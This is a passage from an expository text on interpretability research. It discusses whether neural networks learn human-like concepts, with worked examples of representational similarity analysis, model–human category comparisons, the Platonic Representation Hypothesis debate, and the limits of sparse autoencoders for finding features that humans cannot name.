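The follow-up study *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the training set-up caused much of the orbit network's failure. It first examines the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with a random embedding, so before training, the embeddings of neighbouring positions are no more alike than those of distant ones. An ordinary probe on the embeddings of Vafa and colleagues' published network explained only 86% of the variance in the coordinates, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. A network with such a poor map of positions can't calculate distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on them.

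Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates instead. At first, small errors built up until some predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the networks learned to handle imperfect input.

The networks then predicted orbits well, but those given 100 earlier positions didn't learn Newton's approach. Probes of these networks explained about 0.998 of the variance in the ellipse's parameters, such as the lengths of its axes, and about 0.9 of the variance in the force. When the researchers gave a network only the two most recent positions, the figures were about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

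Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show how fast the planet is moving, and the force determines how that motion changes. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

Suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where the acceleration has size 1, and Δt is 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), its acceleration is (−1, 0), towards the sun. Without using an ellipse, the formula gives (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is the correct next point on the circle.

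The network with the longer memory made better predictions because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the less Newtonian network.

The researchers recovered the force only after choosing a set-up that suits Newton's law, and a scientist studying an unknown law couldn't choose one so easily. They also relied on probes rather than interventions, so the study partly translates the networks' states into human concepts but doesn't fully explain the mechanism. They probed only for ellipses and forces, and would have missed any third method.

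Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that the ellipse-fitting network has a world model, though not Newton's. People usually predict where a thrown ball will land without solving equations of motion. On this view, the original network's failure to predict forces shows only that it lacked the expected method, and it may still have had a coherent one.

Kepler's and Newton's methods give the same answer for an undisturbed planet, so correct predictions of such orbits can't show which method a network uses. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where fitting ellipses fails. If a second star passed close to the planet, for example, the planet would leave its ellipse, and a network that could only continue ellipses would predict the wrong path.

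## Whether models group things as people do

Liu and colleagues probed only for ellipses and forces, so their probes could not have found other concepts. Researchers can also compare a model's whole system of categories with people's, without naming the parts of either. The usual method, representational similarity analysis, compares the distances between items in one system with the distances between the same items in the other.

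### Comparing distances

The analysis has three steps.

1. Choose a list of items, such as animals.
2. Measure how far apart every two items are in each system. For a model, this can be the distance between two activations. For people, it can be a rating of how different the two items are.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances.

Suppose a person rates how different four animals are on a scale from 0 to 10. A small network represents each animal by two numbers: (1, 6) for the robin, (2, 8) for the bat, (5, 2) for the penguin and (9, 1) for the trout. The distance between the robin and the bat is then

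√((2 − 1)² + (8 − 6)²) = 2.2.

Four animals make six pairs, which the table ranks from most to least similar.

| Pair | Person's rating | Rank | Network's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, penguin | 3 | 1 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Robin, bat | 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Penguin, trout | 5 | 3 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Penguin, bat | 6 | 4 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Robin, trout | 8 | 5 | 9.4 | 5 |
| Bat, trout | 9 | 6 | 9.9 | 6 |

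If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36 / 210 = 0.83.

A value of 1 would mean that both systems put the pairs in the same order. The comparison doesn't require knowing what the network's two numbers for each animal stand for. It would also work for a network with 8,000 numbers per animal, because there would still be six distances to compare.

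This last point mattered in a dispute of the 1990s. The philosopher Paul Churchland had argued that a concept is a position in a network's space of possible activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this gives no way to say that two people share a concept, since no two brains have the same neurons and wiring. In response, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained networks with different numbers of units and different input encodings to sort the same items. They found that the distances between items were similar across the networks. Neuroscientists later developed this method of comparing distances further. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), its most powerful use may be to compare different people's brains, different species, or brains and artificial networks.

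Despite the correlation of 0.83, the person puts the robin closest to the penguin, while the network puts it closest to the bat. By distance, the network groups the animals by whether they fly or swim, which separates the two birds. Yet the two numbers it gives each animal add up to 7 for both birds and 10 for the other two animals, so a simple probe could pick out the birds perfectly. Distances show which differences are large in a system, but the system can also represent smaller ones.

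### Robins, penguins and typicality

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. For example, they see a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) combined two of Rosch's datasets with one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which gave them people's ratings of how typical 1,049 items are of their categories, 34 in all. They compared these data with the internal states of more than 40 models, which ranged from 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

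The test of categories used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that the points in each group lie close together. It was set to produce as many groups as people use, and their overlap with people's categories was scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger.

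The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues tested whether a category's more typical members have embeddings closer to the category's name, such as whether "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Most models that generate text one token at a time had a correlation below 0.15 with people's ratings of how typical each member is, while BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality than the input embeddings. These models therefore group items into roughly the same categories as people do, but arrange the members within each category differently.

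Shani and colleagues also compared how economical the two systems are. A category saves effort because it treats different things alike, but it loses information for the same reason. Their objective adds up the two costs:

L = complexity + β × spread.

For N items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on,

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) × (sum of n log₂ n over the groups).

Complexity is 0 when all N items are in one group and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when each item has its own group. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and is used to measure lost meaning. The constant β sets how much that loss counts.

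For the four animals in the invented network, let β be 1. Grouping the robin with the bat and the penguin with the trout gives a complexity of 2 − 1 = 1, a spread of 2.75 and a total of 3.75. Grouping the robin with the penguin and the bat with the trout gives the same complexity, but a spread of 16.25 and a total of 17.25. A lower total is better, so under this objective, dividing the animals into flyers and swimmers is better than dividing them into birds and non-birds.

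The groups that k-means found in the models always scored lower than people's categories. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour compression, while people keep categories that look inefficient but help them reason flexibly. The example suggests instead that the gap arises because people's categories start at a disadvantage. The spread depends on distances in an embedding space, and k-means looks for groups with little spread there, whereas people formed their categories without access to that space.

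The objective is also a poor measure of ability, since Shani and colleagues found no correlation between a model's score on it and its results on a test of general knowledge. The finding about typicality doesn't depend on the objective and is the stronger result, though it mostly concerns single words in the first layer of the network.

### From descriptions to words

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models descriptions instead of single words. In their reverse-dictionary task, the prompt contains a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ends with a new description and an arrow. The model should then write the matching word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite".

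The items were 1,854 everyday objects from a public database called THINGS. Given a description of an object, Meta's LLaMA3-70B gave the right word 79.5 percent of the time after one example and 89.5 percent after 24. To check that it wasn't just copying, the researchers included the test description in the prompt with a wrong label, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

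Xu and colleagues took the activation at the final arrow as the model's representation of the object. The distances between these representations changed little when the prompt contained 120 examples instead of 24, with representational similarity analysis giving a correlation of 0.97. The researchers then used the representations to predict human judgments and compared them with two older kinds of word vectors.

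| Test | FastText word vectors | DeConf sense vectors | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings of how similar two words are | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Correct predictions of which of three objects a person finds the odd one out | 43.5% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| Objects assigned to the right human category | 77.9% | 85.1% | 90.6% |

Guessing would score 33.3 percent on the odd-one-out test, and people disagree often enough that no method could score above about 67.7 percent. LLaMA3-70B scored a little more than halfway between these figures. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

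It did better at ordering objects along a scale, such as animals by speed. In 48 of 52 combinations of a category and a property, the correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5, and the median was 0.82.

The researchers also used the representations to predict brain activity in three people who looked at pictures of 720 of the objects. The predictions worked in many visual areas, especially those that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places, but a set of vectors based on human similarity judgments explained more of the activity in early visual areas, which process simpler visual features. The predictions relied on weights fitted separately for each point in the brain, so their success shows that the model's representations contain relevant information, but not that they arrange it as the brain does.

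Differences in method could explain much of the contrast with Shani and colleagues' results. A full description preceded by examples shows which sense of a word is meant and what the task is, while an input embedding carries no context. Xu and colleagues also computed a centre for each human category from its labelled members, then assigned each remaining object to the nearest centre. K-means had to find the categories without labels, which is harder. For the scales, Xu and colleagues gave the model the two extremes, such as the fastest and slowest animal, and measured positions along the line between them. This resembles adding the two numbers in the invented network, which separates the birds although the plain distances don't.

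So a model may contain an ordering that people use even if the model isn't organised around that ordering. Xu and colleagues tested three kinds of human judgment, none of which was typicality, so their success doesn't contradict the earlier failure on typicality.

### The odd one out

How similar two things seem depends on what other things are present. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. If the third item is a table, the tomato and milk go together because both are food, but if it is wine, the milk may go with the wine because both are drinks. For this reason, psychologists often show people three things and ask which is the odd one out.

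Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to two models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. Both models are long out of date. The 1,854 objects in THINGS form about 1.06 billion sets of three. The researchers collected 4.7 million answers from each model, for the same sets that people had judged.

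They then looked for a short list of numbers for each object that would predict the answers. Every number had to be zero or positive, and most had to be close to zero, so that a large value on a dimension would mean the object has a lot of one property. They kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier work had found 66 for people.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
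| Own choices predicted by the 66 dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest rate possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that were easy to interpret | 60 | 57 | 62 |

The percentages measure only how well each system's dimensions describe its own choices. To compare the systems, Du and colleagues correlated the systems' dimensions. People and both models shared 38 of the 66 dimensions, but the researchers counted any correlation above 0.2 as a match, which is generous. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one.

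People and the models shared dimensions such as animals, food and vehicles. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red and black. The models had some that people lacked, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. People still understand these concepts, and Du and colleagues point out that people may treat vegetables as part of a broader dimension for food.

The last row of the table shows that six of ChatGPT's dimensions and nine of Gemini's had no clear single label, but neither did four of the dimensions from human choices. Some of the models' unlabeled dimensions may therefore come from the method, or may be mixtures like those in people's own judgments, rather than concepts only machines have.

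Du and colleagues inferred these dimensions from answers alone because they had no access to the models' activations. With two open models, they could compare answers and activations. For Llama 3.1, similarities based on its choices had a correlation of 0.51 with people's, and distances between its activations had a correlation of 0.49. For Qwen2-VL, which also processes images, the figures were 0.70 and 0.42. The activations came only from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images, which may explain the gap. But even for Llama 3.1, the correlation between its choices and the distances between its activations was only 0.55.

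One model can therefore appear to have two different systems of categories, depending on how researchers measure them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) drew a similar contrast with earlier models. It estimated the relations among 30 items using methods that included listing each item's features and choosing which of two words was closer to a third. The estimates from different methods were consistent for people but not for the models.

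### Do models converge on one system?

There is little point in asking whether machine categories in general match human ones unless different models group things in related ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and co-workers proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images.

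Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They took each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many were the same. If A and B are the two sets of k neighbours, the score is the average over all items of

(number of items in both A and B) / k.

In the four-animal example with k = 1, the bat's nearest neighbour is the robin for both the person and the network, and the trout's is the penguin. The nearest neighbours of the robin and the penguin differ between the person and the network, so the score is 0.5. In Huh and co-workers' data, more capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

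*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence between models comes from how it is measured. On some measures, two unrelated networks score higher if their activations are longer lists of numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to score well by chance.

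To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They took the score that only 5 percent of these results exceed, τ, as the new zero:

calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

If the raw score is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, for example, the calibrated score is 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.14.

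Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For a global measure, which uses the similarities between all items, the correlation between the pair's agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For a measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which things are near each other but not on the overall arrangement.

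*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) disputed what "near" means here. When an item's ten nearest neighbours come from a collection of only 1,024 items with few cars, any car may count as close to any other. The paper searched among up to 15 million items, where a car's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model but a caption about the same make for a language model. The share of common neighbours fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent, but it stayed stable when the number of neighbours also grew with the collection. Pairs of models that both learned from images, or both from text, still agreed fairly well. Language and vision models thus seem to share broad categories but to arrange the items within them differently.

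In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important difference is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. They connected all the items with the shortest possible set of links and counted how many links two models shared. In the four-animal example, the person and the network have the same three links (robin–bat, robin–penguin and penguin–trout), so they agree perfectly by this measure. Larger models shared more links as well as more neighbours, even after calibration. When the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths, agreement fell and the advantage of larger models weakened.

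The person and the network have now scored 0.83, 0.5 and 1, although neither has changed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that much of the dispute arises in the same way, because each group applied a test of different strength to similar models. They also found that about 88 percent of the links that models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so You and colleagues' global measure adds little to the local one. They question Gröger and colleagues' negative result because calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the global trend kept its direction. Whether models converge globally is therefore still open.

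Some similarity between models may not reflect anything they have learned about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.86 between untrained models and 0.61 between trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared design. The trained models were also most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

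Even perfect agreement among models wouldn't show that people share their concepts. Models learn from overlapping text by similar methods, so they could all learn a distinction that no person makes. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered images within a category almost identically when given long captions, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Shani and colleagues found that language models agree poorly with people about which members of a category are typical. The two studies used different items and measures, so their results can't be combined directly, but they show how models could agree closely with one another and still differ from people. Such cases would be a good place to look for concepts that only machines have.

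### What a list of items can miss

A correlation can be high even when the model misses a distinction, because each distinction affects only some of the pairs. The 1,854 objects in THINGS form about 1.7 million pairs. If a list of that length included ten edible and ten poisonous mushrooms, only 100 pairs, or about 0.006 percent, would contain one of each. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would score almost as well as one that could, even though it would be unsafe to use for planning meals.

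Low correlations can mislead too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that compute both simple and complicated properties of their inputs. The simple properties dominate the distances, so two networks that perform the same complicated calculation can look less similar to each other than either does to a network that computes only simple properties. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found that when the inputs have a symmetry, a network can encode them in many ways that work equally well but give different distances. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports that in a simple type of network, similar distances reliably indicate similar functions only if something forces the network to adopt one particular set of distances.

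It can also be unclear what a model's representations are about. Suppose a state occurs when a model processes a picture of a cat, and also when it processes one of a fox at dusk. The state might represent cats, in which case it is wrong about the fox, or it might represent "cat or fox at dusk", in which case it is right both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods behind the Platonic hypothesis can't solve it, since the distances between representations are the same on either reading.

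These comparisons mostly help people predict which objects a model will treat as alike, and roughly where its groupings will differ from theirs, as with colour. Du and colleagues' labels add a partial translation of the models' choices into human terms. None of this shows how the models produce those choices, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use the representations they found when it writes ordinary text. Researchers could test whether it does, for instance by moving the representation of a penguin towards that of a robin and checking whether the model starts to describe penguins as flying.

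The choice of items is the biggest obstacle to finding anything alien. THINGS contains objects that have names and are common in everyday American life. Every item therefore already belongs to a human category, and the comparison can only show how a model arranges things that people have already sorted. The state that Pierucci and colleagues imagine, which responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord and a late branch in a program, would not respond to any item on the list. A better test would use the models to help select some of the items, much as Schut and colleagues searched for chess concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

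## Internal features that nobody can name

Unlike a comparison based on THINGS, a sparse autoencoder needs no list of named objects. It learns features from a model's activations, and people try to name them afterwards. If no name fits a feature, the feature might be a concept that only the machine has. But the autoencoder may instead have divided the activations badly, or the labelling may have gone wrong. Recent studies show that both problems are common.

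### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Sparse autoencoders rely on a conjecture called the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can represent more features than an activation has numbers, because only a few features are active at a time. For each activation h, the autoencoder calculates a strength z for every feature on its list and sets most of the strengths to zero. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions d, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b:

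ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

Training adjusts the directions, the constant and the rule for calculating strengths to reduce this loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

Here |h − ĥ|² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The rest is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its strength. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

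Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild it exactly as either 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or 5 × (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty (λ times the sum of the coefficients) is 0.7 for the pair of features and 0.5 for the single one. Training would therefore favour (0.6, 0.8), even if people had names for the other two directions and none for this one. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not a person can understand them.

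The method also relies on some human theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it assumes features are directions and that few of them are active at once.

### How the labels are made and scored

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Nobody can study that many features by hand, so a language model writes the labels:

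1. The researchers collect up to 15 passages in which a feature is most active.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes a short description of what the passages have in common, such as "math expressions".
3. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini receives the description and 100 test passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do.
4. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

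Labelling and scoring methods vary. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the labelling model's prompt contains ten documents that activate the feature and ten that don't. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses "fuzzing", in which the scoring model is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, a model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the predictions are compared with the real values.

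A label can score highly on a test even if most of the passages it fits don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and its label fits all of those passages and 2 percent of the others. In a test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages, the label would be right about 99 times out of 100. In 100,000 ordinary passages, it would fit the 100 that activate the feature and about 2,000 that don't. The label might be "legal text" when the feature responds to something much narrower, which people may or may not have a word for.

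### Features with poor labels

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, labelled every feature in two autoencoders for a small model, Pythia 160M. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features. The labels scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter of them scored below 0.62, which is not much better than guessing.

These features are the obvious place to look for concepts that only machines have, but a feature can also score low for ordinary reasons. The labelling model may have missed the pattern, or the feature may mix several human concepts. Some features are active on more than 10 percent or even 50 percent of tokens, and researchers were unsure whether they were by-products of training the autoencoder. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they reflect real properties of the model and sorts them into types. One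 type tracks a token's position in the text, and another relates to entropy, a measure of uncertainty. People have both concepts, but a labelling model that looks for a shared topic in 15 passages would probably miss them.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) objects that researchers can't set the unreadable features aside, because if some features match human concepts and others don't, an account of the model has to explain how the two kinds interact. The paper adds that features can each be readable without being clearly distinct from one another.

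### Activation that no feature explains

Autoencoders also leave part of each activation out. The usual measure of how much they capture is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. For one of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders the figure was 0.85, so 15 percent of the variance was missing.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct, using two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this missing part, and usually much more of the variation in its size. Larger and smaller autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages.

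The half that the formula can predict may contain features that a larger autoencoder would learn. But in the middle layers, the other half stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, provided that the number of active features was fixed. New autoencoders trained on this half alone gave worse reconstructions and features that were harder to label. Leaving it out worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it isn't just noise with no effect on the model.

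There are more ordinary explanations for this half, although it is the most tempting candidate for something alien among all these leftovers. A sparse autoencoder looks for separate directions, so it may handle other shapes badly, such as the circles that represent weekdays. Engels and colleagues also reduced this half by using what autoencoders had found in earlier layers, which suggests that some of it depends on features researchers already had.

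### Features that change with the random seed

A "seed" determines the random numbers an autoencoder starts from. If the autoencoder discovered the concepts a model really has, a different seed should produce the same list of features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by matching the features of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They counted two features as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The two autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their features. Two larger ones for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30 percent.

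Many of the unshared features were readable. One, whose label scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but it had no close match in the other autoencoder. A readable feature may therefore appear in one autoencoder and not another, so a list of features from one autoencoder is not an inventory of the model's concepts.

The share of stable features depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder keeps for each activation. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of features were stable when the autoencoder kept the 64 strongest, 56 percent when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256.

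In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75 percent. Many features returned in nearly every run, while a smaller group returned in almost none.

The labels for the unstable features mostly described capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words, so these features don't look like deep machine concepts. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of their labels and 11.3 percent of the labels for stable features. Removing unstable features also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

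But together, the unstable features cover much the same region of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders with different seeds divide up one region in different ways, much as a surveyor can locate any point in the same field by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and southeast. This is Quine's problem again, because several complete descriptions fit the evidence and nothing in the evidence singles one out.

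Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the right features by building artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and mixed about 20 features out of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. An autoencoder would therefore probably miss a machine-only concept that a model rarely used, and a feature it finds that has no good name may match nothing in the model.

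### Readable features from random numbers

How well a name fits a feature is weak evidence of whether the feature represents a human concept or an alien one. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, which erased everything the models had learned, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels for the autoencoder's features scored about as well as those for the trained version.

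A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a feature can respond to a single word, and a label that names the word will score well. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores fell to about chance. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models stayed closely tied to one or a few tokens.

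Korznikov and colleagues made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The labels for these features scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The restricted autoencoder also scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the normal one, on a test of editing facts. In this test, researchers might try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

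The restriction is looser than it sounds, because a direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees. When the directions were completely fixed, the autoencoder explained only 58 percent of the variance and did worse on the editing test. Learning therefore helps, but the usual scores barely reflect how much was learned.

### Readable features that do nothing

A feature can also have a good name but no visible effect. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained very small language models on artificial languages with rules they wrote. One consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, as in "plus 3 4". To finish such an expression, a model has to track how many parts are still missing.

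The autoencoder found a feature that was active exactly when one more part was needed, and this feature looked like the model's counter. The researchers gave the model unfinished expressions that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts, and set the feature to its largest positive value, zero and its largest negative value. The model wrote the correct number of parts every time. Similarly, in a model of simple English, changing a feature that was active only on adjectives had essentially no effect on how many adjectives the model wrote.

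These models had only two layers, and a failed intervention doesn't prove that a feature is useless. Menon and colleagues also obtained features with real effects after they changed the training to reward such effects. Still, the experiment shows that a name has to be tested by intervention. It is just as possible that a feature nobody can name has a large effect on what a model does.

### Locating a feature before naming it

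Pierucci and colleagues base their proposal on that possibility. They call the set of distinctions a model represents and uses M. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have, and X is the rest:

X = M \ H.

Human concepts that the model lacks are in none of these sets. What belongs to H depends on people as well as the model, so X can shrink when people learn something, even if the model stays the same.

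Locating a representation is different from interpreting it. In 1967 astronomers found a radio source that pulsed every 1.3 seconds. They could point a telescope at it and predict the next pulse before anyone knew it was a spinning neutron star. Similarly, researchers could specify a direction in a model's activations, measure when it is active and learn what changing it does, without being able to say what it represents. They would understand it by prediction, and perhaps partly by mechanism, but not by translation.

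A candidate for X must recur across contexts, have specific effects when researchers change it, and resist every attempt to name it. Pierucci and colleagues add two safeguards. Researchers should compare each change with an equally large one in a random direction. They should also choose candidates on one set of data and test them on another, because anyone who searches thousands of features will find some that look striking by chance.

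The autoencoder studies show that passing all three tests may be hard. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more autoencoders had better labels on average, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same for stable features. Features that recur therefore tend to be easier to name, which is some evidence against a large X. However, this evidence covers only what autoencoders can find, and it relies on label scores that even random networks can achieve.

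Whether people can name a feature is the weakest test of whether it lacks human conceptual structure, because the result depends on how hard they have tried. For example, the networks trained to multiply seemed to use a mess of frequencies until someone arranged the numbers in a different order.

Pierucci and colleagues compare the lack of known cases to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. A network could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding refusal, sentiment and other familiar concepts. Part of their answer is that probes can find only what people have labelled. Even when a method needs no labels at the start, researchers often count it as successful only if people can label what it finds. *Position* (2025) suggests using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, which would at least start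 from the model's representations.

This explanation is plausible, but it only removes a reason to think that X is empty. It also applies less to studies that score a random sample of features or all of them, such as those by Korznikov and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose. Those studies found features without good names, but didn't establish that the features were machine-only concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi stated the problem in similar terms a year earlier. They distinguish the concepts a machine has, C_M, from those a person has, C_H. They call a concept alien if it is in C_M but not in C_H and people could never learn it. They conjecture that generally intelligent systems built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. The conjecture would still allow for many alien concepts that have little effect on behaviour.

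The conjecture, which they generalise into the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is hard to test because nobody has settled how to measure "few" or "vital". They mention the fraction of variance explained as a possible measure for the principle's weak version. But this measure can mislead. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations, an autoencoder explained 71 percent of the variance while recovering less than a tenth of the true features.

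### Counting properties

Pierucci and colleagues' counting argument seems to promise a proof that some of a model's distinctions lie beyond human description. A very small network shows what it proves. Take three units, each either off (0) or on (1). They have 2³ = 8 possible states:

000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111.

A property, in the argument's sense, is any set of these states. "The first unit is on" is the set {100, 101, 110, 111}, and "exactly one unit is on" is {001, 010, 100}. Each of the eight states is either in a set or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 properties. Most have no natural name. For example, the simplest way to describe {000, 011, 100} may be to list its members.

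Twenty such units have about a million states and therefore about 10³¹⁵⁶⁵³ properties. With an alphabet of 30 characters, people could write only about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ different descriptions of 1,000 characters, so almost all the properties would have no description that short.

When there are infinitely many states, some properties of those states have no finite description. To prove this, we can number the finite descriptions and assign a different state to each number. We then form a set that includes state n exactly when the property in description n excludes it. This set differs from every described property in at least one state, so no finite description fits it.

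But suppose the three-unit network answers "yes" when at least two units are on. Its answer depends on one property, {011, 101, 110, 111}, which is easy to describe. If the network ignored all three units and always answered "yes", there would still be 256 properties, because the count depends only on the number of states.

The argument for infinitely many states also applies to a mercury thermometer if the height of the mercury can vary continuously. There are more sets of possible heights than descriptions, but nobody would conclude that the thermometer has concepts humans can't understand. The same argument applies to human brains if their states vary continuously.

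Another difficulty is that Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as a kind of description. Any property that a model computes then has a finite description, namely the model's code and weights, together with a statement of which internal result to check. A property with no finite description therefore can't be among the distinctions the model uses. The important question is whether the properties a model does use have descriptions short and clear enough for people to understand, and counting can't answer it.

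Pierucci and colleagues themselves leave that question to experiments, so the argument makes X possible but does little to make it likely.

### What models learn from human text

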